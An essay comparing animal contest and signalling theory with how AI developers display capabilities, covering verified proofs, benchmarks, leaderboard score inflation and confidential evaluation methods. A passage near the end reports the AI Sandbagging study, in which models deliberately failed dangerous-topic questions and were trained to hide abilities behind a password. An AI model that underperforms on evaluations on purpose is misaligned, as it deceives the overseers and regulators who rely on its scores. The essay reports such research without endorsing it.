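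Leimar and McNamara conclude from such cases that an animal's prospects after the contest matter more than the threat of retaliation that Maynard Smith and Price emphasised. The evolution of weapons fits this conclusion. In many species, weapons began small and dangerous, then became larger, easier to compare and better suited to pushing than to killing. By contrast, the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps evolved to do damage.

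An AI company's managers can only guess what would happen to the company if it lost the race. They may therefore refuse to back down, like honeybee queens that fight to the death, even if the company could survive in second place.

### Toads, flies and fish

One of the best-known early experiments on assessment used common toads. Males wrestle over females, and larger males have deeper croaks. In 1978 Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced males that were holding females and played recorded croaks when a rival approached. Rivals attacked less often when the recorded croak was deep. They also attacked large defenders less than small ones whichever recording was playing, so pitch was not their only source of information. A year later Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon published their study of roaring in red deer, whose contests broadly match the prediction that animals begin with behaviour that takes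 little effort and carries little risk.

Parker got the idea of assessment from dung flies. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he recalls watching males fight over females at cow pats, usually with an obvious difference between them in size or ownership. He was depressed to learn that Maynard Smith and Price had published their model of equal rivals when he was already drafting a paper about such differences.

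A male dung fly guards his mate while she lays her eggs, and other males try to pull her away. In *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker (1981) found that the attacker was almost always the larger male, yet took the female in only 20–25% of struggles. The owner's existing grip probably helps him. Attackers gave up sooner when the owner was larger relative to them. Struggles between two small males lasted about as long as those between two large ones, but struggles between a large male and a small one differed in length, so relative size seems to have mattered more than absolute size.

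The attacking flies did not know how many eggs the female still had to lay, and they fought equally hard whatever the number. Owners were less persistent the longer they had been guarding her, when fewer eggs remained, so their behaviour did follow the value of what they were defending.

Cichlid fish provided more direct tests of the sequential assessment game. In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) put together pairs of fish that clearly differed in weight. When the difference was smaller, fights lasted longer and more often moved from tail beating to mouth wrestling.

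*Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* tested a wider range of weight ratios, from pairs of nearly equal weight to pairs in which one fish weighed almost five times as much as the other. The fish generally displayed side-on, then bit, then wrestled with their mouths and finally circled each other, although these stages overlapped. Contests were shorter when the weights were more unequal. But when a pair completed a stage and moved to the next, the length of the completed stage didn't depend on the weight ratio. The model predicts this if all pairs escalate on roughly the same schedule and unequal pairs stop earlier.

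### Leaving at one's own limit

An animal could also learn nothing about its rival and leave when it reached its own limit, as in the war of attrition. Weaker animals would usually reach their limits sooner, so the stronger animal would still tend to win. Biologists call this self-assessment, as opposed to mutual assessment, in which an animal gives up because its rival seems stronger.

Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, describe several models of this kind. The simplest is the war of attrition without assessment, in which each animal persists for as long as its own condition allows. In the energetic war of attrition, the limit is a quantity of energy, and animals may differ in both how much they have and how fast they use it. The cumulative assessment model adds the harm that a rival inflicts. A stronger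 rival drives the loser to its limit sooner, but despite the model's name, the loser does not assess its rival and responds only to the energy it has used and the harm it has suffered.

For years, biologists looked for mutual assessment by checking whether contests were shorter when the rivals differed more in size. They found this pattern in nearly every species they studied. But Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, used simulated contests to show that self-assessment produces the same pattern.

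Suppose, for example, that animals come in sizes from 1 to 10, and each gives up after as many minutes as its own size, whoever the opponent is. If the rivals differ by 8, the loser must be size 1 or 2, so the contest lasts one or two minutes. If they differ by 1, the loser can be any size from 1 to 9, so contests last five minutes on average when all such pairs are equally common. Contests are therefore shorter when the size difference is bigger, even though no animal assesses its rival.

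Taylor and Elwood addressed this problem by examining the loser's and winner's strength separately. Under mutual assessment, a stronger winner should shorten the contest, because the loser finds out sooner that it is outmatched. Briffa and Elwood pointed out that cumulative assessment would have the same effect, so biologists also need to examine evenly matched pairs and how the fighting develops.

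| | Sequential assessment | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the loser leaves | It seems weaker than its rival | Its own effort has used up its reserves | Its effort and injuries have reached its limit |
| Effect of a larger difference in strength | Shorter contest | Shorter contest | Shorter contest |
| Effect of a stronger loser | Longer contest | Longer contest | Longer contest |
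| Effect of a stronger winner | Shorter contest | No effect, or slightly longer | Shorter contest |
| Two strong equals compared with two weak ones | Same length | Longer contest | Longer contest |
| Intensity | Rises from one stage to the next | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

Dung flies do well on this stricter test, since evenly matched struggles lasted about as long whether the males were large or small, but other species do badly. In Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (2019), Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood describe amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males fight tugs-of-war over females. Heavier losers held out longer, but the winner's weight made no difference. Males of one orb-weaving spider stop grappling to stretch out their long front legs, as if to compare them, but again the winner's size did not affect how long the contest lasted.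 Male stalk-eyed flies seemed to compare the width of their eye stalks, but researchers later reanalysed the data and found that only the loser's own size mattered.

Male fallow deer jump forward and clash less often as a fight goes on. Briffa and Elwood regard this as compatible with self-assessment but not with mutual assessment. Arnott and Elwood note that few experiments on mammals can separate the two, so even the parallel walk of red deer is weaker evidence of mutual assessment than it seems.

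In the first experiment on speckled wood butterflies, a male that had briefly taken over a patch of sunlight always beat its former owner, as if both respected ownership. Later observers overturned this result, finding that the former owner usually won the patch back. Leimar and McNamara also describe a cage experiment in which a male that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer, so part of its persistence came from its own experience.

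Researchers could easily repeat the old mistake with AI companies. A company far behind the leader probably also has less money. If it drops out early, the leader's results may seem to have discouraged it, when it would have run out of money anyway. A better test would compare companies with similar resources that face leaders of different strength. If displays work, the companies facing stronger leaders should drop out sooner.

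### How common mutual assessment is

Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, conducted a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes from earlier studies of 36 species. Each effect size measured how strongly the length of a contest was related to a trait of the winner or the loser. When rivals had met at random, contests were longer if the loser was stronger, but their length had no consistent relationship with the winner's strength. When rivals were evenly matched, stronger pairs fought for longer, which also counts against sequential assessment. The pattern was similar in species that fight with physical contact and those that fight without it. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species follow the rules of a war of attrition.

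They also found that most species don't fit the assumptions of those models. The original war of attrition, for instance, assumes no physical contact, but many of these animals bite or wrestle. So the meta-analysis shows that losers seldom respond to the winner's strength, but it shows less clearly what they do respond to. Rivals did escalate less when they differed more in strength, which favours assessment, although this relationship varied more from study to study.

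The method may undercount mutual assessment. A species is classed as self-assessing if the loser's strength has a clear effect on contest length and the winner's does not, but a small study can easily miss a real effect of the winner's strength. Studies that time contests also leave out any animal that sees a larger rival in the distance and never approaches. If displays work best at that stage, these studies would miss much of their effect.

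Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) object to sorting species into two groups at all in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*. They argue that an individual can change its method of assessment between contests or even within one, and that mutual assessment lies midway between considering only oneself and considering only the opponent. Peixoto was also an author of the meta-analysis.

Mangrove killifish back down from larger rivals during the displays before a fight, according to Scientific American, but once fighting starts they seem to learn nothing more about each other. When hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker raps on the defender's shell. The attacker appears to use self-assessment, while the defender responds to how the attacker raps. Giant cuttlefish take the rival into account. According to *Giant Australian cuttlefish use mutual-assessment to resolve male-male contests*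 (2015), a male waited longer before resuming a contest if he was small or his opponent was large.

Experience can also change the method of assessment. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* describes an experiment in which 316 pigs each had two contests, and some had intense fighting experience in between. In the first contest, the winner's weight had no effect on how long the pigs took to escalate. In the second, contests with heavier winners escalated sooner, but only among pigs without the extra fighting. The pigs with the most experience behaved as if they again considered only themselves.

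Gathering information about a rival can also reveal one's own weakness. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, modelled animals that know their own strength and can put effort into finding out their opponent's. In a contest such as a tug-of-war, that effort informs both sides. A weak animal can then avoid a hopeless fight, but its opponent may also discover that it is weak, and a strong animal that knows this always presses its advantage. Weak animals may therefore do better by leaving both sides uncertain. An AI developer that enters a public benchmark to see how it compares similarly risks showing its rivals that it is behind.

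Animals might seem to have the most reason to assess a rival when fights are dangerous. In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) expected to find mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons and self-assessment in the others. They took Pinto and colleagues' database, removed traits that had no influence on who won, and added newer studies, which gave them 80 effect sizes from 36 species.

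The result was almost the reverse of what they expected. The 22 species that fight with weapons showed self-assessment on average. Their contests were longer when losers were stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. Of the 14 other species, five seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment and four neither. Species varied a good deal around the averages. Mantis shrimps, for example, strike each other with great force but do seem to assess their rivals.

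Massote and colleagues suggest that large weapons evolve where losing is ruinous. Animals in such species have to fight whoever the opponent is, so information about the opponent is of little use. Male fig wasps that lose rarely reproduce, whereas male damselflies that lose can often find another territory, and some damselfly species do assess their rivals. This pattern fits the theory of fatal fighting, but nobody has measured the lifetime success of winners and losers across enough species to test it properly. A simpler explanation could be that animals are unable to judge a rival while grappling with it, or that those with the largest weapons are also the best at withstanding them. Some species switch from mutual assessment during displays to self-assessment once they start using their weapons.

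Most of this research is about individuals, but AI companies are groups. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (Rayner, Green and colleagues, 2025) covers 633 contests between groups of mongooses in Uganda over 21 years. These conflicts account for at least a tenth of adult deaths with a known cause. Rayner and colleagues expected rival groups to compare their strength, which depends mainly on how many adult males they have.

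In the 253 contests with good enough records, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of males in the losing group raised the odds of a physical fight by about 68%. If groups were comparing themselves with their rivals, more males in the winning group should have made a fight less likely. Instead, the estimate was a 27% increase in the odds, though this could be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for a decrease of at most about 11%. The records also included groups that fled on sight, so this study avoids part of the problem with timed contests.

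Rayner and colleagues suggest that a mongoose group has plenty of time to learn its own strength but very little to assess another group's before a fight. AI companies, by contrast, can study a rival's products for months. If lack of time prevents mutual assessment, AI companies should be better at it than mongooses, but the extra time won't help much if the obstacle is high stakes.

On the evidence so far, mutual assessment occurs, but it is probably not how animals usually settle contests. In Massote and colleagues' data, it appears in about a third of the species that fight without weapons and is not the typical pattern in species that fight with them. It seems to be most common early in a contest, while the rivals are still displaying, and when the loser can try again elsewhere. A developer that has already spent heavily on a race it believes it must win is in a very different situation.

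## What makes a display of strength hard to fake, in animals and in AI

A display can settle a contest only if the rival believes it, and an animal has an obvious reason to look stronger than it is if it can. Maynard Smith and Parker call this "bluff". Their examples are manes, crests and ruffs of hair, which make an animal look larger without making it better at fighting. Bluff is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than real strength, and hair takes fewer resources to grow than muscle.

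### When bluffing pays

Maynard Smith and Parker start with a population of honest assessors, in which the larger animal always wins a fight and animals of equal size escalate some of the time. Then a mutant appears that looks one size larger than it is. It may act on its apparent size or, more cautiously, on its real size. A cautious bluffer never fights, because every opponent it would be willing to attack sees the bluffer as larger and retreats.

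Suppose a prize is worth V = 10, an injury subtracts D = 20, and a third of an animal's opponents are smaller than it, a third the same size and a third larger. An honest animal gains 4.2 per contest on average. A bluffer that acts on its apparent size gains 6.3, and a cautious bluffer gains 6.7. If opponents can't tell bluffers from honest animals, bluffing spreads through the whole population.

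Animals might then evolve the ability to judge real size, but this isn't always an advantage. It helps when two rivals look equal but differ in size, because the animal knows whether to press on or leave. It hurts when the rivals are equal but look different. Other animals let appearances settle such a contest, so an animal that goes by real size sometimes attacks an opponent that thinks it is larger and fights back, and sometimes fails to press one that would have run away. If both situations are equally common, judging real size is an advantage only when D is less than 2V. With V = 10 and D = 15, the gain is 6.7 and the loss 3.3. With D = 40, the gain is 2.5 and the loss 7.5. Bluff can therefore persist even where animals could detect it, most probably in species that can injure each other badly.

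This model covers only contests in which the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize. In those contests, a more valuable prize makes it more worthwhile to detect a bluff. AI developers that put a very high value on the lead should therefore have good reason to check each other's scores.

### Index, handicap and convention

An index is a signal that an animal cannot fake because it depends physically on the quality it shows. For example, a light funnel-web spider cannot shake its web like a heavy one unless an experimenter adds a lead weight to it. Maynard Smith first called such signals "revealing handicaps" and later renamed them indices, according to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019).

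The word "handicap" came from Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist who proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail impresses females because it is a burden that only a high-quality male could survive. Many biologists doubted this until *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a model in which handicaps remain reliable signals of quality. In the model, each male has a fixed quality q and chooses how much to advertise, a. Females see only the advertising and infer a quality p from it. A male's fitness w(a, p, q) falls as a increases and rises as p increases.

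Grafen proved that if better males advertise more and the outcome is stable, females must be inferring quality correctly. Advertising must also be costly, and the ratio

(∂w/∂a) / (∂w/∂p)

must increase with q. The top of this fraction is negative, so the condition means that a little extra advertising hurts a better male less, relative to what he gains from a better reputation.

In one of Grafen's examples, q is a male's basic chance of survival, and advertising at level a reduces it to q^a. Suppose his number of mates is proportional to the cube of the q that females infer from his advertising, and the worst males have a q of 0.2. A male with q = 0.8 then advertises at level 6.9 and has a 21% chance of surviving. A male with q = 0.5 advertises at level 3.5 and has a 9% chance. If the weaker male also advertised at 6.9, females would mistake him for the stronger one, and he would have four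 times as many mates if he survived. But his chance of surviving would drop to 0.8%, so bluffing would cut his expected number of mates by more than half.

Grafen wrote about males and females because they are easier to picture than abstract senders and receivers, but he meant the argument to apply more widely. Penn and Számadó accept the mathematics but deny that it supports Zahavi's original idea that waste itself makes a signal believable. In their view, honesty depends on the cost of cheating, and a cost to honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* supports them on this point, concluding that honest signals can cost almost nothing as long as faking them would cost enough. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* goes further and predicts that honest signals will usually be efficient.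 An AI company's display, however expensive, is therefore credible only if a weaker company would find the same display more expensive or gain less from it.

A display that takes little effort for anyone to make can also be honest, if exaggerating leads to a fight. Biologists call this a conventional signal, because any mark would work as long as all the animals read it the same way. Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that such signals can be stable, and Hurd developed Enquist's model in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997).

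Imagine that strong birds have a dark patch and weak birds a pale one, and that growing either colour does a bird no harm. Each bird attacks any opponent that claims to be its equal and flees from one that claims to be stronger. If an opponent claims to be weaker, the bird pauses to let it escape. The prize is worth 10 points. Each bird loses 3 points in a fight between equals, and a weak bird loses 9 in a fight against a stronger one.

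An honest weak bird gets nothing from a strong opponent. Against another weak bird it fights on equal terms and can expect 5 − 3 = 2. A weak bird with a dark patch gets the full 10 from weak opponents, which flee, but strong opponents attack it as an equal and it loses 9. If half of all opponents are strong, honesty earns 1 on average and bluffing 0.5. If a fight against a stronger bird cost only 7, bluffing would earn 1.5 and the convention would collapse. In general, with C(1) for the cost of fighting a stronger opponent and C(0) for the cost of fighting an equal, bluffing fails when

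C(1) − C(0) > V/2.

The penalty for being caught therefore has to grow with the prize. For a prize of 100, the two costs would have to differ by more than 50.

Hurd also asked what happens if one of the two signals harms the animal that gives it. As the harm increases, the weak animals end up giving that signal, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Zahavi's idea. A strong animal can win by fighting, so it has less to gain from a display that prevents the fight and is less willing to accept harm to give one.

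Punishment of this kind does occur. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes a cooperative fish whose colour signal is kept honest by the reactions of other fish. But researchers can easily see conventional signals where none exist. For decades the textbook example was the house sparrow, whose males have a black bib that supposedly shows their rank. Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, combined 13 published studies with six unpublished ones. The average relationship between bib size and dominance was weak, at 0.23, where 0 means no relationship, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.45. The published studies showed a medium-sized effect that had shrunk over the years, while the unpublished ones showed almost no effect.

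Biologists drew wrong conclusions from the sparrow literature because enough small studies gave striking results by chance, and those were the studies people read. Neither the sparrows nor the researchers had to cheat. Anyone who judges AI developers by their announcements faces the same problem, except that the developers choose what to announce.

| What keeps the display honest | Among animals | Closest case in AI |
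|---|---|---|
| Index: it depends directly on the strength it shows | Spiders shaking a web | A computer-checked proof |
| Handicap: it costs a weaker sender more | Advertising in Grafen's model | A result that takes enormous computing power |
| Convention: others test exaggerated claims | Coloured patches in Hurd's model | A score for a model that anyone can try |

Conventions probably work less well between AI developers than between Hurd's birds, because a strong developer has no way to attack a weak one for claiming to be its equal. Instead, customers test such claims by using the product, and the penalty for exaggeration is their disappointment. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* shows that a signalling system can survive if signals are honest on average, so a display can be useful without being perfectly honest. But average honesty is less helpful to a rival deciding whether to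 give up, because the rival needs to know about one particular developer.

### AI results that are hard to fake

A computer-checked mathematical proof comes closest to an index, because nobody can publish a valid proof without having one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

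The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matches a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. These programs checked an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of them have been proven unable to accept an invalid proof.

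Checking the proof was also quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland published the files and commands, so any rival with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic.

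However, a check certifies only what the code states, which may be less than what the paper states. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A passage from that post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

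The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample. One would be enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim there are infinitely many.

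Most AI capabilities can't be shown by a proof that others can check, so developers rely on tests. Test results are much harder to fake if outsiders write the test and keep the questions secret. Questions from public tests spread across the internet and get into training data, so a model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using more than 1,000 new problems written in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little difference, so their public scores were roughly right.

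Rivals can also compete directly, as stags do when they lock antlers. On Game Arena, a platform from Google and its subsidiary Kaggle, AI models play chess and other games against each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that every pair of models plays more than a hundred games, and that the code for the rules and for the software connecting the models to the game is published. With a hundred games and no draws, luck would typically shift a win rate by about five percentage points, so a 70–30 result between equally strong models would be very unlikely. Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deception (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

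Winning these games is hard to fake, but it shows only skill at the games. Google points out that specialised chess programs would beat all the general models. Yet nobody thinks the makers of those programs are about to win the AI race. Google also had a stake in the outcome as the organiser, since its own Gemini 3 models led every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Open rules make cheating difficult, but Google still chose which games to include.

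One way around this is to let the contestants set the questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models gave each other short pieces of code and asked what the code would output. Running the code gave the right answer, so no judge was needed. Over 50 rounds, the prompt encouraged each model to find questions that it could answer and its opponents could not. Weaker models could rank stronger ones consistently. A follower could therefore, in principle, use its own model to find out how far behind it is, if the leader lets it question the leading model. But models also wrote questions that suited their own abilities, so the results depend partly on which models take part.

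### Scores that developers can inflate

A developer that runs its own tests decides which ones to report and how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time. If it gets four attempts at each question and needs only one correct answer, it will score about 94%. Both numbers are accurate, but a rival that compares the 94% with its own single-attempt score will greatly overestimate how far behind it is.

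Public leaderboards are supposed to prevent this by testing everyone the same way. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions over three months, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the same period, and the start-up Reka tested one.

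Suppose that luck moves a model's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer enters 27 identical copies and publishes the best result, that result will be about 20 points too high on average. With 10 copies it will be about 15 points too high, and with one copy there is no bias. The ranking would stay the same if every developer's score were inflated equally, but a developer that enters one copy is at a disadvantage against those that enter many.

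Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that any developer may enter as many versions as it likes. The 17-point difference between the identical copies is small enough to be luck, but a developer that can discard its unlucky scores will still usually publish a lucky one. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though anyone can reproduce the statistical argument.

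Training for the test can raise a model's score more than luck can. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is very close to what Maynard Smith and Parker meant by a mane. The Llama 4 model that Meta listed on the Arena leaderboard was a similar case. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They also added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

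Customers and rivals caught this bluff quickly because they could use the released model. Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions in private, but a score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. New votes remove most of the luck, since a lucky score rarely repeats. Training on Arena's conversations still gives developers an advantage, however, and the organisers still share those conversations with developers whose unreleased models they test.

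A demonstration can mislead in the same way even when everything in it is real. OpenAI's 722 papers contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable record on research problems, but someone who heard only about the 372 successes would get a very different impression. A model that succeeds on 9% of problems has about a 99% chance of succeeding on at least one in 50 attempts, and its developer could show the public only that one.

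### What a genuine result leaves open

Even a perfect check on a display leaves a rival unsure of much that it wants to know. A Lean file is the same whether the proof took an afternoon or a year's computing budget. OpenAI said its models had worked for about three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), but nobody can confirm this from the proofs. The amount of effort matters because a rival that could match it might not be behind.

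A rival also can't tell from a proof how much of the work people did. Alpöge describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end. OpenAI listed itself as the only author of its 722 papers, which left the role of its mathematicians unclear. If an exceptional mathematician supplied the main idea, the result is partly evidence about the company's staff, and a rival might respond by hiring mathematicians.

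Even people who accept a proof may not understand it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the Lean check and began writing an explanation for human readers. The second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 intermediate statements that it did not prove. A rival could be certain that Anthropic had the proof without knowing whether the method would work on anything else.

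Displays also tend to show a model at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Google researchers, distinguishes a model's ceiling, which ordinary benchmarks measure, from its floor, which they mostly miss. It tries to measure the floor with 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, including on slightly altered versions of a question. Most of the mistakes involved reading images. A famous proof is evidence about the ceiling. For a company that sells AI systems to hospitals or banks, the floor may matter more, and a follower with a lower ceiling and a higher floor would have no reason to leave that market.

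A rival deciding whether to retreat most needs to know who will win, and even honest displays can be of little help in predicting that. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model reached the top of the Arena leaderboard on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead back the next day. Even if all three scores had been exact, a follower could not have predicted from them who would be ahead a year later, so it would not have had enough confidence to give up a very valuable prize.

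### Hidden strength

Rivals can also underestimate a developer that has not shown what it can do. The leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's mathematics papers came from an unreleased model, and outsiders learned how good it was when OpenAI decided to publish. On Arena, a developer can test a model anonymously, receive the score privately and withdraw the model.

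Animals have less reason to hide their strength. In Hurd's model, a strong bird can wear the pale patch of a weak one and then attack. Weak opponents take it for an equal and fight instead of fleeing. If the fight reduces the strong bird's gain by 1, it ends up with 9 instead of the 10 it would have won without a fight by showing its strength. Hiding strength therefore leaves the bird worse off whenever fighting a weaker opponent involves any loss.

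The same logic gives an AI developer some reason to reveal a large lead if that would persuade rivals to stop competing. But the developer may doubt that they would stop, or may worry more about what a display would give away, so its silence is hard to interpret. In Grafen's model, females assume that a male who advertises as little as possible is of the lowest quality, because any better male would have advertised more. A rival that applied this rule to AI companies would sometimes mistake a secretive leader for a weak competitor and keep racing against it.

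Tests can also miss strength, because doing badly on purpose is easy. A developer might want a low score if a high one would bring extra safety requirements. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while performing normally on general tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password.

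If the questions are new and the conditions fair, a high score is therefore an index, because it proves that the model can do at least that well. But a low score may understate what the model can do. This is less of a problem for a leader that wants to discourage others than for a follower trying to find out whether a quiet competitor is really behind.

### Checking a score without seeing the model

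A leading developer that wants others to believe a score for an unreleased model can run the test itself, but then rivals have to trust it. It can instead hand the model to outsiders, but that risks leaking the trained parameters, which are its most valuable secret. The outsiders, in turn, worry about showing the developer their questions, because it could train on them.

One solution is to run the test on a specially protected chip. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads the questions into a sealed part of the processor that neither can look into. The chip runs the test and signs a statement of which program it ran and the score. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that this protection slowed most requests to a language model by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for large models with long inputs.

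The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip, which may be in the developer's own building. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory of servers with protected Intel and AMD processors and extracted the secret keys that the processors use to sign their statements. A developer with such a key could sign a false score, so the evaluator would need to control the building, or at least inspect it.

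A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why, does not require trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a short code computed from the model's parameters, which commits the developer to that model without disclosing it. When the evaluator later supplies questions, the developer proves that this exact model produced the answers. The proof would fail if the developer had switched to a different model.

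This takes much more computing than sealing a chip. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. At that speed, an exam of 544 questions could take 136 hours, even with only one run per question. Each proof was under 200 kilobytes, so a rival could easily store and check it. Newer systems may be faster, but the developer still has to do far more computing than the test alone requires.

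Both methods prove only that a particular model gave particular answers. The proof would still be valid if the questions had leaked beforehand. Unless the evaluator limits the number of entries, a developer could also register 27 models, test them all and reveal only the best, as happened on Arena. Neither method can show that the developer has no stronger model on another machine, or that it has stopped training one.

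## What an AI capability display costs, gives away and brings in

A stag can roar at a challenger without first fighting him. The size and condition his roar reveals come from years of feeding, most of which he would have done even without this challenger. An AI developer, by contrast, can't show that it leads the race until it has built something better than its rivals have, and building it is most of what racing involves. By the time a rival sees the result, both companies have already raced that far. If either of them cut safety work to get there, the display comes too late to prevent it.

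Once the system exists, however, showing what it can do takes very little extra money.

### Building a system and showing it off

Benchmarks are the cheapest displays. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running the firm's whole Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests, on that OpenAI model at $3,013.30. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and newer models can use far more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for Anthropic's best model, which would cost at least $15,500 at Anthropic's prices, even with the largest discount on all the input.

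Solving a famous mathematical problem costs more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried at the time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running costs are unknown, but Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

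Building the models costs far more still. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Salaries are extra. An older study by Epoch AI, a research group, found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a leading model.

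| | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Running the Intelligence Index on one leading model | $3,000 to $15,500 or more |
| OpenAI's attempt on several famous mathematics problems | $15 million at public prices |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million |
| All of OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre, before running costs | $38 billion |
| OpenAI's planned spending on computing, 2026 | $50 billion |

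The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the last figure also comes from Epoch AI. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $137 million a day. A $3,000 benchmark run equals about two seconds of that spending, and the mathematics effort equals about two and a half hours.

So displaying is much cheaper than racing if we count only the cost of showing a finished system, but not if we include the cost of building it. Which figure matters depends on what a rival can still save. A display can prevent only future spending, because the rival can't recover what it has already spent. A stag that walks away after the roaring avoids nearly all the effort and risk of injury in a fight, whereas a developer that drops out after seeing a rival's third model saves only what it would have spent on a fourth and any after that.

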